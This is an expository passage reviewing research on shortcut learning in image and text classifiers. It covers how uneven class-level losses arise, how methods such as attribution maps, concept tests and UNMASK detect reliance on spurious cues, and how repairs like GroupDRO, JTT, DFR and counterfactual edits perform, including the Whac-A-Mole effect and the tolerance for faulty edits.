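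Weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, also harmed some classes, so uneven losses are not specific to teaching a model to ignore something.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that ambiguous labels explain much of the apparent harm from augmentation. ImageNet gives each picture one label even if several would be correct. On the 50 most affected classes, strong cropping lowered accuracy by 5 points under the original labels but only 1 point when any plausible label counted as correct. For "barn spider", the strongest cropping gave the best accuracy on the second measure.

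The remaining losses come mostly from confusion between related classes. A crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to label wheels as cars. Cropping can also strengthen a shortcut. If a crop of a person in an academic gown shows only the cap, the network learns to predict the gown from the cap.

This is why Balestriero and colleagues could not solve the problem by leaving the harmed classes uncropped. Protecting "wheel" requires changing how the "car" pictures are cropped, so Kirichenko and colleagues used milder cropping for the classes that the network increasingly predicted by mistake.

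| Training | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong cropping | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild cropping | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong cropping except for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder cropping for 50 mistakenly predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Their method achieved about half of mild cropping's gain on the affected classes, with almost no loss on average. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes another method and reports smaller class-dependent effects on five datasets.

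Generated images can widen or narrow such gaps, depending on the generator. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) added images to a pet-breed dataset in which some breeds were rare. Images from a small generator, FastGAN, widened the accuracy gap between common and rare breeds by 20.7%, and in one run lowered accuracy on Birman cats from 47.5% to 30.0%. Images from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a much larger generator, narrowed the gap by 13.1%.

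### Balancing groups without discarding data

When developers balance a dataset, part of the accuracy loss comes from discarding examples. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared disease classifiers across ten groups defined by sex and age, scoring them by a correlation between predictions and correct labels. Training on a balanced subset of the real images lowered the mean score from 0.784 to 0.728 and raised the worst group's score from 0.172 to 0.204. Keeping all the real images and adding 40,000 balanced synthetic ones raised the mean to 0.852 and the worst group's score to 0.33. However, training with synthetic images gave a higher mean than the full real dataset alone only when it included about 20,000 or more real images.

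A method can narrow the gap between groups without making any group better off. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared 13 alternatives with standard training on celebrity photographs. Eleven had lower average accuracy and lower worst-group accuracy than standard training, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. One method narrowed the gap from 6.8 to 5.9 points while worst-group accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2%.

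### What developers can measure before deployment

Lost accuracy on familiar data is the easiest drawback to measure. Developers train one model with the correction and one without, then compare them on the same held-out test set.

Lost core information is harder to measure, since an invariant model may score poorly either because the core feature is weak or because the correction removed part of it. Developers need test data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, and at least one other invariant model for comparison. Even then, they learn only which method preserves more information, not how much both have lost.

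Developers can measure whether accuracy falls more in some groups than in others if they have group labels and enough examples in each group. With 50 test examples and 80% accuracy, the standard error is almost 6 points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. For augmentation, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing how often each model misses or wrongly predicts each class. Neither check can detect a loss in a group that nobody recorded.

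Researchers can also measure how much a finished model depends on a cue. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 16 versions of each chest X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages. They then biased a classifier by adding 0.5, 1 or 2 to its log-odds score for every female patient. The ordinary test loss hardly changed at first, going from 0.444 with no bias to 0.445, 0.443 and then 0.502. The average loss over the generated versions rose at every step, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919.

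Their *counterfactual flip rate*, the share of decisions that change when the generator alters age or sex, doesn't require disease labels. In a test on a second hospital's images, it was 14.3% for the classifier without added bias and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. The first figure may be high because of generator errors as well as real dependence on age and sex, so the rate is more useful for comparing classifiers than for judging one alone.

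The benefit of ignoring a cue is harder to measure in advance than the drawbacks because it depends on how the cue will behave at deployment. Developers can compare plausible values for that behavior with the break-even point, but other features may change too. When Tanaka and colleagues tested their models on types of function absent from training, R² was −0.16 or lower in every condition, including those with rank-based features.

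## How well can shortcuts be found and repaired after training?

Developers can remove a cue before training only if someone has already identified it. They can use post-hoc detection to search a trained model for unidentified cues, then try to repair the model.

### How the detection methods work

*Attribution maps* give each pixel or word a score for its contribution to a prediction. A common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the model's output. At every layer it divides a unit's relevance R among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions z:

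R_j = R · z_j / Σ_k z_k

If a unit has relevance 4 and receives 6 from one unit and 2 from another, those two units get relevance 3 and 1. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applies the method to a network trained to recognise smiles in photographs where a bold watermark usually accompanied a smile. The maps highlight the watermark, and for some faces they show little relevance at the mouth.

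Each map explains only one prediction, so a developer might have to look through thousands. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar maps into clusters, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to a different rule. In a set of coloured digits, for example, one cluster contained digits the network recognised by colour, and another contained digits it recognised by shape.

*Concept tests* measure how strongly a model responds to a feature that a person has chosen. The developer collects examples with and without the feature and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's internal activity on the two sets. The classifier's weights give a direction v that represents the feature. If a is the internal activity and h is the rest of the network, the sensitivity is

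S = ∇h(a) · v,

the rate at which the output rises as the activity moves in that direction. A concept test can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to test.

*Influence rankings* rank training examples by their estimated contribution to a prediction. If the top-ranked examples all have the same hospital tag, the tag may explain the prediction. *Error searches* look for subgroups where the model does badly and for what their members have in common.

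*Edit tests* are stress tests that measure how far the output moves. Measuring the change in the model's score is better than counting changed decisions. Suppose the core feature adds 1 to the score for the correct label, two nuisance cues add 0.8 each, and any positive total gives the correct answer. The total is 2.6. Reversing either cue lowers it to 1.0, so the decision stays the same, but reversing both gives −0.6 and a wrong answer. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports an experiment with eight planted cues, in which a test that counted changed decisions found nothing in three of five runs, whereas a test based on the score found all eight.

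### Planted signals and a blinded study

To measure how often detection fails, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each signal marked one class, so that in the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

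They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding the signal to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class. For the normal networks used as a comparison, this share was below 10%. They then compared explanations from the two kinds of network using three measures:

- *Known-signal detection* is the similarity between the affected network's explanation of a marked image and the true explanation, which highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
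- *Cause for concern* is the similarity between the two networks' explanations of an unmarked image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the explanation would alert a developer who had never seen the signal.
- *False alarm* is the similarity between the two networks' explanations of a marked image. A high value is bad, because the explanation may then point to a signal that the network ignores.

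The table shows the results of four attribution methods for the tag in hand X-rays. The scores measure visual similarity, where 1 means identical.

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

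The maps usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew to examine tagged images, but they also partly highlighted it for normal networks that did not use it. Guided backpropagation scored best on the first measure and worst on the other two, so its maps depend less on what the network has learned. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background. Concept tests could detect the tag and the stripes when researchers tested for them specifically, but could not detect the blur.

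The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. The paper treats values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the methods the maps of unmarked images differed between affected and normal networks. But a developer usually has no normal version of the network to compare with.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Using either one type of explanation or predictions alone, participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants about possible planted signals. The table shows the median ratings.

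| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, affected model | Told, normal model | Told, affected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told of the signal, those with explanations gave the affected models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those without. The explanations therefore made people somewhat more cautious, but none of these groups clearly rejected the affected models. Among people who had been told, only those using the concept test clearly rejected them.

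Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these measures cannot be compared across types of explanation, because each type has its own similarity scale. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 networks of each, and tested it on the other 30 of each. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was 71–89% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. Influence rankings were the most informative type of explanation for all three signals. With them, the classifier was 71–86% accurate even for unmarked images from the other classes.

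So the explanations did contain information about the shortcut, though Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see it. But their classifier had trained on networks with the same planted signal, an advantage that a developer lacks, so the result doesn't provide a way to detect an unfamiliar cue.

### Testing whether a model uses a correlation

Newer methods rely less on people to interpret explanations. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for shortcuts in text classifiers:

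1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
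4. A language model edits the pattern out of real examples without changing their meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's average probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

The last step matters because a model doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its training data. On MNLI, the search found ten patterns, including known ones such as negation (associated with contradiction) and words shared by premise and hypothesis (associated with entailment). BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, with the same result in all three training runs. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of one label by ten.

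Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on film-review sentiment, where the patterns should be core features. The statistical test selected ten patterns in each of two datasets. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough for an edit test, and none of those counted as a shortcut. That is the right result, probably because of how the edits were designed. An edit that removes "awful" but keeps the review negative has to express the same opinion in other words, so the classifier still has evidence for its prediction. The check used one model and one training run.

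The patterns can also serve as group labels for repairing a model. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which mentions of identity groups are correlated with toxicity. Six of the ten patterns found there contained identity terms, covering all of the dataset's eight annotated groups except "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer with nine of the patterns as group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. The same repair with hand-made group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, though in a separate study.

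A simpler search, which looked for single words associated with a label and applied the same statistical test, led to 68.2%. But with a different repair method, the patterns from single-word statistics gave better results than UNMASK's (69.3% against 66.0%), so how useful a search is can depend on the repair that follows it.

HANS tests natural language inference models on sentence pairs whose shared words are a misleading guide to entailment. The best repair raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about 4 points.

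UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can express, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. Its edits do not always preserve the label, although 94 of 100 did in an audit of accepted edits. When several patterns occur in one text, the method removes them together, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of any one pattern.

### Why the data cannot identify the nuisance

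Edit tests can show that a model relies on a feature, but the training data do not determine whether the feature is a nuisance. Lin, Zhu and colleagues made this argument in a 2022 paper on learning invariance without known environments, and *Peel, Don't Whack* gives a short proof for a simple case.

Suppose two developers have the same pictures, labelled "water" or "land", but one wants to sort birds and the other habitats. Both the bird and the background usually match the label, so either aim fits the training data equally well.

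The developers disagree about what a classifier should do when the two features conflict. For a waterbird on land, the first wants "water" and the second wants "land". Any answer is right for exactly one of them, so no classifier can do better than chance for both on such pictures. If it is 80% accurate for one developer, it is 20% accurate for the other.

A nuisance cue can match the training labels more often than the intended feature does, so developers can't tell the two apart by how well they predict the labels. They need information from outside the data, such as group labels, edits known to preserve the correct answer, or an understanding of the task. In UNMASK, the language model supplies this information. Its instructions are to propose patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, so it has to draw on its existing knowledge of language.

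### Four ways to repair a model

Once developers know the cue, the simplest repair is to retrain the model with more weight on examples from rare groups (*reweighting*). This requires a group label for every training example.

Sagawa and colleagues' *group distributionally robust optimisation* (GroupDRO) adjusts the weights during training. It aims to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

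min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. Switching completely to the worst group at every step would make training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight w_g and multiplies it by exp(η L_g) after each step. With η = 0.01, a group whose loss is 1 higher than another's gains about 1% in relative weight per step. If the difference persists for 100 steps, the group's relative weight grows 2.7 times.

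A large network can memorise the few examples in a rare group. Every group's training loss then approaches zero, so reweighting the groups has little effect. GroupDRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large network parameters, or early stopping. It uses group labels for both the training data and the validation data that developers use to choose settings.

*Just train twice* (JTT) uses a first model's errors in place of group labels for the training data. Developers train a model briefly, collect the examples it gets wrong, and then train a second model with those examples counted, for example, 100 times each. If the first model relies on the background, its errors will mostly be birds on backgrounds unusual for their type. JTT still needs group labels for the validation data, and the first model must make enough errors. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of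 their CivilComments comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training examples.

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction. Developers retrain this layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group, so they need group labels only for that dataset. The method assumes that the network has already learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

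*Peel, Don't Whack* reports cases where a network has learned enough for retraining the last layer to work, and cases where it has not. Its method retrains either the whole network or only the last layer on edited images. With a network pretrained on ImageNet and tested on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, retraining the last layer gave 95.7% worst-group accuracy, and retraining the whole network gave 98.2%. With a network trained from scratch on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues, retraining the last layer gave 19.0%, and retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. The second network had barely learned to recognise the animals, so a new last layer could not help much.

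### Repairs and edits on the same benchmarks

The same paper compares these repairs with edited training data, using the same pretrained network, optimiser and number of training steps for every method. The table shows averages over three runs on Waterbirds. Average accuracy weights groups by their proportions in the training set. The last column gives the share of test predictions that changed when the researchers swapped the background.

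| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group | Average | Changed by background swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.1% | 98.0% | 13.1% |
| JTT | Validation | 80.6% | 95.8% | 12.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | None | 85.6% | 94.9% | 5.7% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 86.3% | 96.5% | 9.6% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.2% | 93.8% | 8.4% |
| Exact edits from a hand-made list | None | 94.0% | 97.9% | 1.5% |
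| Exact edits chosen from the model's mistakes | None | 93.5% | 97.5% | 1.9% |
| Generated edits | None | 80.0% | | |

ShortcutProbe searches for directions in the network's features that seem to carry a shortcut, then retrains the last layer to rely on them less. It needs held-out examples with ordinary class labels. The exact edits cut each bird out along its known outline and paste it onto a new background photograph of the kind used to build Waterbirds.

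DFR comes within two points of the exact edits on worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy is about four points lower. It also depends more on the background, and 8.4% of its predictions still change when the background is swapped. A model can therefore do well on its worst group without being counterfactually invariant. The exact edits have an advantage on the swap test because they train the model on the same kind of swap. DFR is much faster, taking seconds once the group labels exist, while the edits require retraining the whole network.

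The paper didn't tune the competing methods for each dataset, and it shortened JTT's schedule. The published figure for JTT on Waterbirds is 86.7%. A tuned comparison might narrow some of the gaps.

Edits do less well on four other benchmarks, as measured by worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars shows cars with two nuisance cues, an urban or rural background and a second object. CelebA's task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender. Spawrious shows dog breeds in locations that change between training and testing. Its one-to-one version mostly pairs each breed with one location, and its many-to-many version pairs groups of breeds with groups of locations.

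| Method | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| GroupDRO | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| Exact edits from a hand-made list | 94.1% | | | |
| Generated edits | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

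Exact edits gave the best result wherever they were possible, but they were possible only for images that researchers had assembled from separate parts. CelebA photographs were not made this way, so a person's gender can't be changed by swapping a part. Generated edits failed on CelebA, while DFR achieved twice the worst-group accuracy of standard training.

ShortcutProbe did well without group labels on three of the five benchmarks. It gained nothing on Spawrious, possibly because the held-out images came from the training data, where the model made almost no mistakes. Two other methods that infer groups, EIIL and SPARE, improved on standard training by less than three points on Waterbirds.

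Repairs that depend on rare examples also fail if the training data contains none. In the cat-and-dog pictures, each of the four cues agreed with the label 95% of the time. All four contradict the label in about 6 of every million images, so the 8,000 training images probably included no such examples. Worst-group accuracy was 0.2% for JTT, 34.4% for GroupDRO and 43.6% for DFR. Edits can create the missing combinations, so the full method with exact edits reached 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

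### Searching from the model's mistakes

A hand-made list of edits requires developers to know the cues in advance. *Peel, Don't Whack* also tests a search that starts without a list:

1. For each class, collect up to 200 held-out images that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, and the 500 training images it classifies correctly with the most confidence.
2. Caption both sets with a vision-language model and find concepts that are more common in one set than in the other.
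3. Have a language model turn the differences into hypotheses about the context, such as "a seaside setting", and discard those about the object itself.
4. Turn each hypothesis into an edit that adds or removes the feature.
5. Apply the edits and keep those that move the model's score more than comparison edits do.
6. Train a new model with the confirmed cues randomised, then repeat the search on that model.

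In Waterbirds, 93% of the landbird images the model found difficult showed water, compared with none of those it classified confidently. The contrast is this clear partly because half of the landbirds in the validation set are on water, which gave the model many chances to make mistakes that reveal the shortcut. In the many-to-many version of Spawrious, however, the held-out images contained none of the test locations, and the model made at most five mistakes per class.

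The researchers first compared each edit with slight changes in brightness or sharpness. This test was too lenient because any large edit tends to shift the score of an image chosen for its extreme confidence. It approved 10 of 30 placebo edits, which replaced a feature with another of the same kind, such as one forest with a different forest. After seeing the results, the researchers added placebos to the comparison, which reduced the false approvals to zero without changing which edits the search finally selected.

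The search identified the background on Waterbirds and both cues on UrbanCars, and the resulting models performed nearly as well as those trained with the hand-made list. It succeeded on only two of five datasets under a keyword rule fixed in advance, mostly because it returned "animals" or "watermarks" where the list had the singular. Allowing plurals raised the count to four.

The success on Waterbirds and UrbanCars depended on what the paper calls an *oracle library*. A language model matched each hypothesis to one of three ready-made operations (swapping the background, toggling a watermark or swapping the second object) or to none. All three change a real nuisance cue in one of the benchmarks, and the researchers built them using knowledge of how the images were made. "Waterfront scenes", "vegetation" and "bamboo" all led to the same perfect background swap, while "a sailboat" and "a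 branch" matched nothing and were dropped. In the first round, the statistical test rejected none of the 89 hypotheses that had a matching operation. The experiment therefore shows that the search can choose the right operation from a short list of good ones, but not that it can invent a new one.

Replacing the library with an image generator lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 93.5% to 80.0%. The generator rarely damaged the bird, but only 14–43% of the accepted test edits across three datasets changed the type of background. On CelebA, the search proposed gender as a cue, but in the first run a checking step discarded the edit because it often altered the hair colour or the person.

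When developers already have a range of plausible rewrites, selecting among them by search may be unnecessary. For MNLI models tested on HANS, accuracy was 64.7% after training on all 12 available kinds of rewrite, 62.8% after training on the kinds selected by the search, and 59.0% after standard training.

### Repairs with very little data

The benchmarks above have thousands of training images and many held-out counterexamples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tests harder conditions. Most of its nine datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, including 8 and 2, respectively, from the rarest group.

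Besides DFR and GroupDRO, the study includes three repairs based on explanations. P-ClArC finds the direction of the cue in the network's internal activity, as a concept test does, and removes that component from the activity for every image. RR-ClArC retrains the model while penalizing its sensitivity to that direction. CFKD generates edited images that change the model's decision, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer changed too. If it did not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

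The table averages the results over the nine datasets.

| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

DFR was the best repair with group labels on Waterbirds but is the weakest here. On most of these datasets, it had only 32 images for retraining the last layer, eight from each group. CFKD needs no group labels, but the teacher standing in for a human expert was a model trained on balanced data. This teacher gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. A real expert would have to judge thousands of images.

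The averages in the table assume correct group labels for every method except CFKD. The study repeated the tests with labels that SpRAy produced from clusters of attribution maps. For four of the nine datasets, the clusters were too poor to use. The usable ones sometimes took extensive tuning by researchers who already knew the cue, so it is doubtful that someone who didn't know it would have found them. On photographs of ovarian follicles, where size is the cue, RR-ClArC raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's.

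When the rarest group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Developers then have little basis for choosing between versions of a repaired model, however good the repair method is.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared repairs that use labels for a known cue throughout training. Their datasets included chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex, and retinal scans with an artificial cue. They tested oversampling of rare groups and several forms of *disentanglement*. Most forms split the network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the cue, then penalise statistical dependence between the two. An adversarial version instead trains the network so that a second classifier cannot recover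 the cue from its representation.

These methods improved classification when the correlation in the training data was strong. The best models combined oversampling with disentanglement and needed about as much computation as oversampling alone. One likely reason the combination worked best is the mismatched penalties that Veitch and colleagues describe. When disease and sex are correlated in the training data, a penalty on dependence conflicts with representing the disease accurately, but oversampling removes that correlation.

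## What happens when removal is incomplete or the edits are faulty?

Real data usually contain several nuisance cues, and developers may be able to name or edit only some of them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that suppressing one shortcut can increase the errors caused by another.

### Suppressing one of two shortcuts

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars benchmark to study this. A model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow, are nuisance cues. In the training set, each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the pictures, independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of 8,000.

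They trained models with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, but sometimes supplied labels for only one cue. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with data that has the same mix as the training set. The first figure in each cell is for standard training and the second is for GroupDRO.

| Cue labels used | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
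|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 14.6 → 4.2 | 11.3 → 26.9 | 68.5 → 56.5 |
| Object only | 15.4 → 31.4 | 11.0 → 0.5 | 68.8 → 54.9 |
| Both | 15.3 → 10.9 | 11.2 → 3.6 | 69.2 → 16.4 |

With only background labels, GroupDRO greatly reduced the accuracy loss from unusual backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from unusual objects. Using only object labels had the opposite effect. Using labels for both cues reduced all three losses, but accuracy on familiar data fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

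Methods that infer groups from a model's early mistakes have a similar problem, because a network can learn its shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, the standard network's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the second object 61%. After two passes, they matched each about 71% of the time. When JTT, one such method, used the errors from the first pass, unusual objects lowered its score by 13.3 points, compared with 11.2 under standard training. When it used the errors from the second pass, unusual backgrounds lowered its score by 23.3 points, compared with 15.3 under standard training.

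Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on pictures with altered textures, which should reduce reliance on texture, seemed to increase reliance on the watermark. After this training, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 points after standard training. But ImageNet has only 50 test images per category, so the difference is three pictures, and the UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

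Their remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, and another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets for a given image. On UrbanCars, this reduced the accuracy losses to 2.1 points for unusual backgrounds, 2.7 for unusual objects and 5.9 for both. Developers have to know both cues, but they don't have to label them in individual images.

### Why errors move between groups

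*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the effect with a linear model that adds up the evidence from a core feature and several cues. The features are independent given the label. Each has a strength equal to the log-odds of its reliability p:

s = log(p / (1 − p)).

A feature that agrees with the label 73% of the time has a strength of 1, and one that agrees 88% of the time has a strength of 2.

A cue is *covered* if the edits replace it with a random value throughout the training data. With enough data, the model then gives it no weight. When the core feature is right, the model's margin is

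M = core strength + strengths of uncovered cues that agree with the label − strengths of uncovered cues that contradict it.

The model is correct if M is above zero. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1, and the background and a watermark each have a strength of 2. The table gives the margin for each group.

| Cues that contradict the label | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
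|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5 | +3 | +1 |
| Background | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Watermark | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Both | −3 | −1 | +1 |

When only the watermark is misleading, the core feature and the background together outweigh it by 3 to 2. Covering the background removes its contribution, so the model gets these images wrong. The worst group's margin rises from −3 to −1, but the model still misclassifies it. Covering only the background therefore makes the model wrong on one more group without correcting any, while covering both cues makes it correct on every group.

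In general, covering a cue lowers the margin of every group in which the cue agrees with the label. Such a group then fails if its margin was positive but no larger than the cue's strength. Worst-group accuracy never falls, because every uncovered cue is misleading in the worst group, so covering any of them raises that group's margin.

The watermark's strength stays at 2 in this example, so an increase in errors on misleading watermarks doesn't prove that the model relies on the watermark more. The model may only have lost a cue that used to compensate.

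Real networks may also shift their reliance to another cue when one is removed. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on photographs with informative backgrounds, watermarks or both, then tested them on images where these cues were misleading. Networks trained with backgrounds alone did worst, those with watermarks alone did best, and those with both fell in between. They infer that removing a weak cue could make a model depend more on a strong one.

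### Testing the rule on images

*Peel, Don't Whack* tests the additive rule on cat-and-dog pictures with four planted cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. A network trained in the standard way reached 99.2% average accuracy but 0% in the worst group. Covering all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

The experiment included every combination of covered cues and tested each network on all 16 groups. Covering one more cue produced 512 changes in group accuracy to compare with the theory. Of these, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant changes went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average where the newly covered cue agreed with the label but a cue left uncovered contradicted it.

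Even in groups where every misleading cue was already covered, covering more cues lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, mostly when the edits covered the last cue. This contradicts the prediction that further covering would do no harm because all the remaining evidence supports the right answer. The prediction assumes that the network identifies the core feature, the animal, correctly, but without the cues it could do so for only about 73% of the animals. It had classified some of the other images correctly only because a cue made up for its mistake about the animal.

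Covering some cues did not make the network robust to others. In a version with eight cues, the edits covered four. On images where only the uncovered cues were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy dropped significantly in 11 of the 15 groups and rose in none.

The losses were much smaller on the version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, where the network started with pretrained features and could recognise the birds well. The watermark agreed with the label 90% of the time. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with neither cue covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, 93.4% with the background covered and 98.2% with both covered.

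A similar pattern appeared in text. An automated search selected kinds of rewrite to add to a model's MNLI training data. Adding the first kind lowered the model's accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%, but with six kinds it reached 62.3%. In a related problem with reward models, correcting one bias can shift the optimised policy towards another.

The theory also assumes that developers edit every training example. In simulations that edited half of them, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, but the model still relied partly on the covered cues and became much less tolerant of faulty edits.

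### How many faulty edits are too many?

A *false accept* is an edited example that a checker approves under its old label even though the edit changed the core feature. For instance, an image generator may accidentally turn a waterbird into a landbird while replacing the background, and the checker may still approve the image as "waterbird".

False accepts make the core feature less reliable in the training data. Suppose it originally agrees with the label with probability p. If a share δ of the edited examples are false accepts, that probability falls to

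p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1).

The model stays correct on the worst group as long as this is higher than the combined reliability of the uncovered cues, σ(R). Here R is the sum of their log-odds, and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The tolerance is therefore

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

If p is 0.95 and one uncovered cue is right 90% of the time, the tolerance δ* is 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%. The table gives δ* for other sets of uncovered cues.

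| Reliability of uncovered cues | σ(R) | Tolerance δ* |
|---|---|---|
| No uncovered cues | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.80 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 5.6% |
| 90% and 60% | 0.93 | 2.1% |
| 90% and 70% | 0.95 | None |

If the edits cover every cue, the core feature only has to remain better than chance. In the last row, the two cues together slightly outweigh the core feature, so the model fails on the worst group even if every edit is perfect.

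In the bird experiment, partial coverage left little room for error. With only the background covered, a false-accept rate of 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The original prediction was a tolerance of 10%, but it assumed that both kinds of bird were equally common. In fact, the rarer kind made up only 21% of the data. If a class makes up a share π of the examples, a model trained on them also learns to favour the commoner class by

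|log(π / (1 − π))|.

Adding this amount to R lowers the predicted tolerance from 10% to 3% with only the background covered, and from 50% to 21% with both cues covered. The corrected figures match the rates at which accuracy broke down, but the correction was derived after the original predictions failed. On the cat-and-dog images, accuracy fell gradually instead of at a threshold, so developers shouldn't treat δ* as an exact limit for deep networks.

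The training method also matters. Suppose the watermark is uncovered and always agrees with the label in training. A false accept might then be a picture of a landbird with the label "waterbird" and the waterbird watermark. Apart from the background, it looks the same as a worst-group test image whose correct label is "landbird". A model that ignores the background and fits the false accept will therefore misclassify the test image. In a simulation with noise-free data, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, when the model first fitted it.

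Regularisation restored some tolerance in the simulation. On the bird photographs, with only the background covered and 5% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 63.4% with regularised training and 47.2% when the network was trained until it fitted every example.

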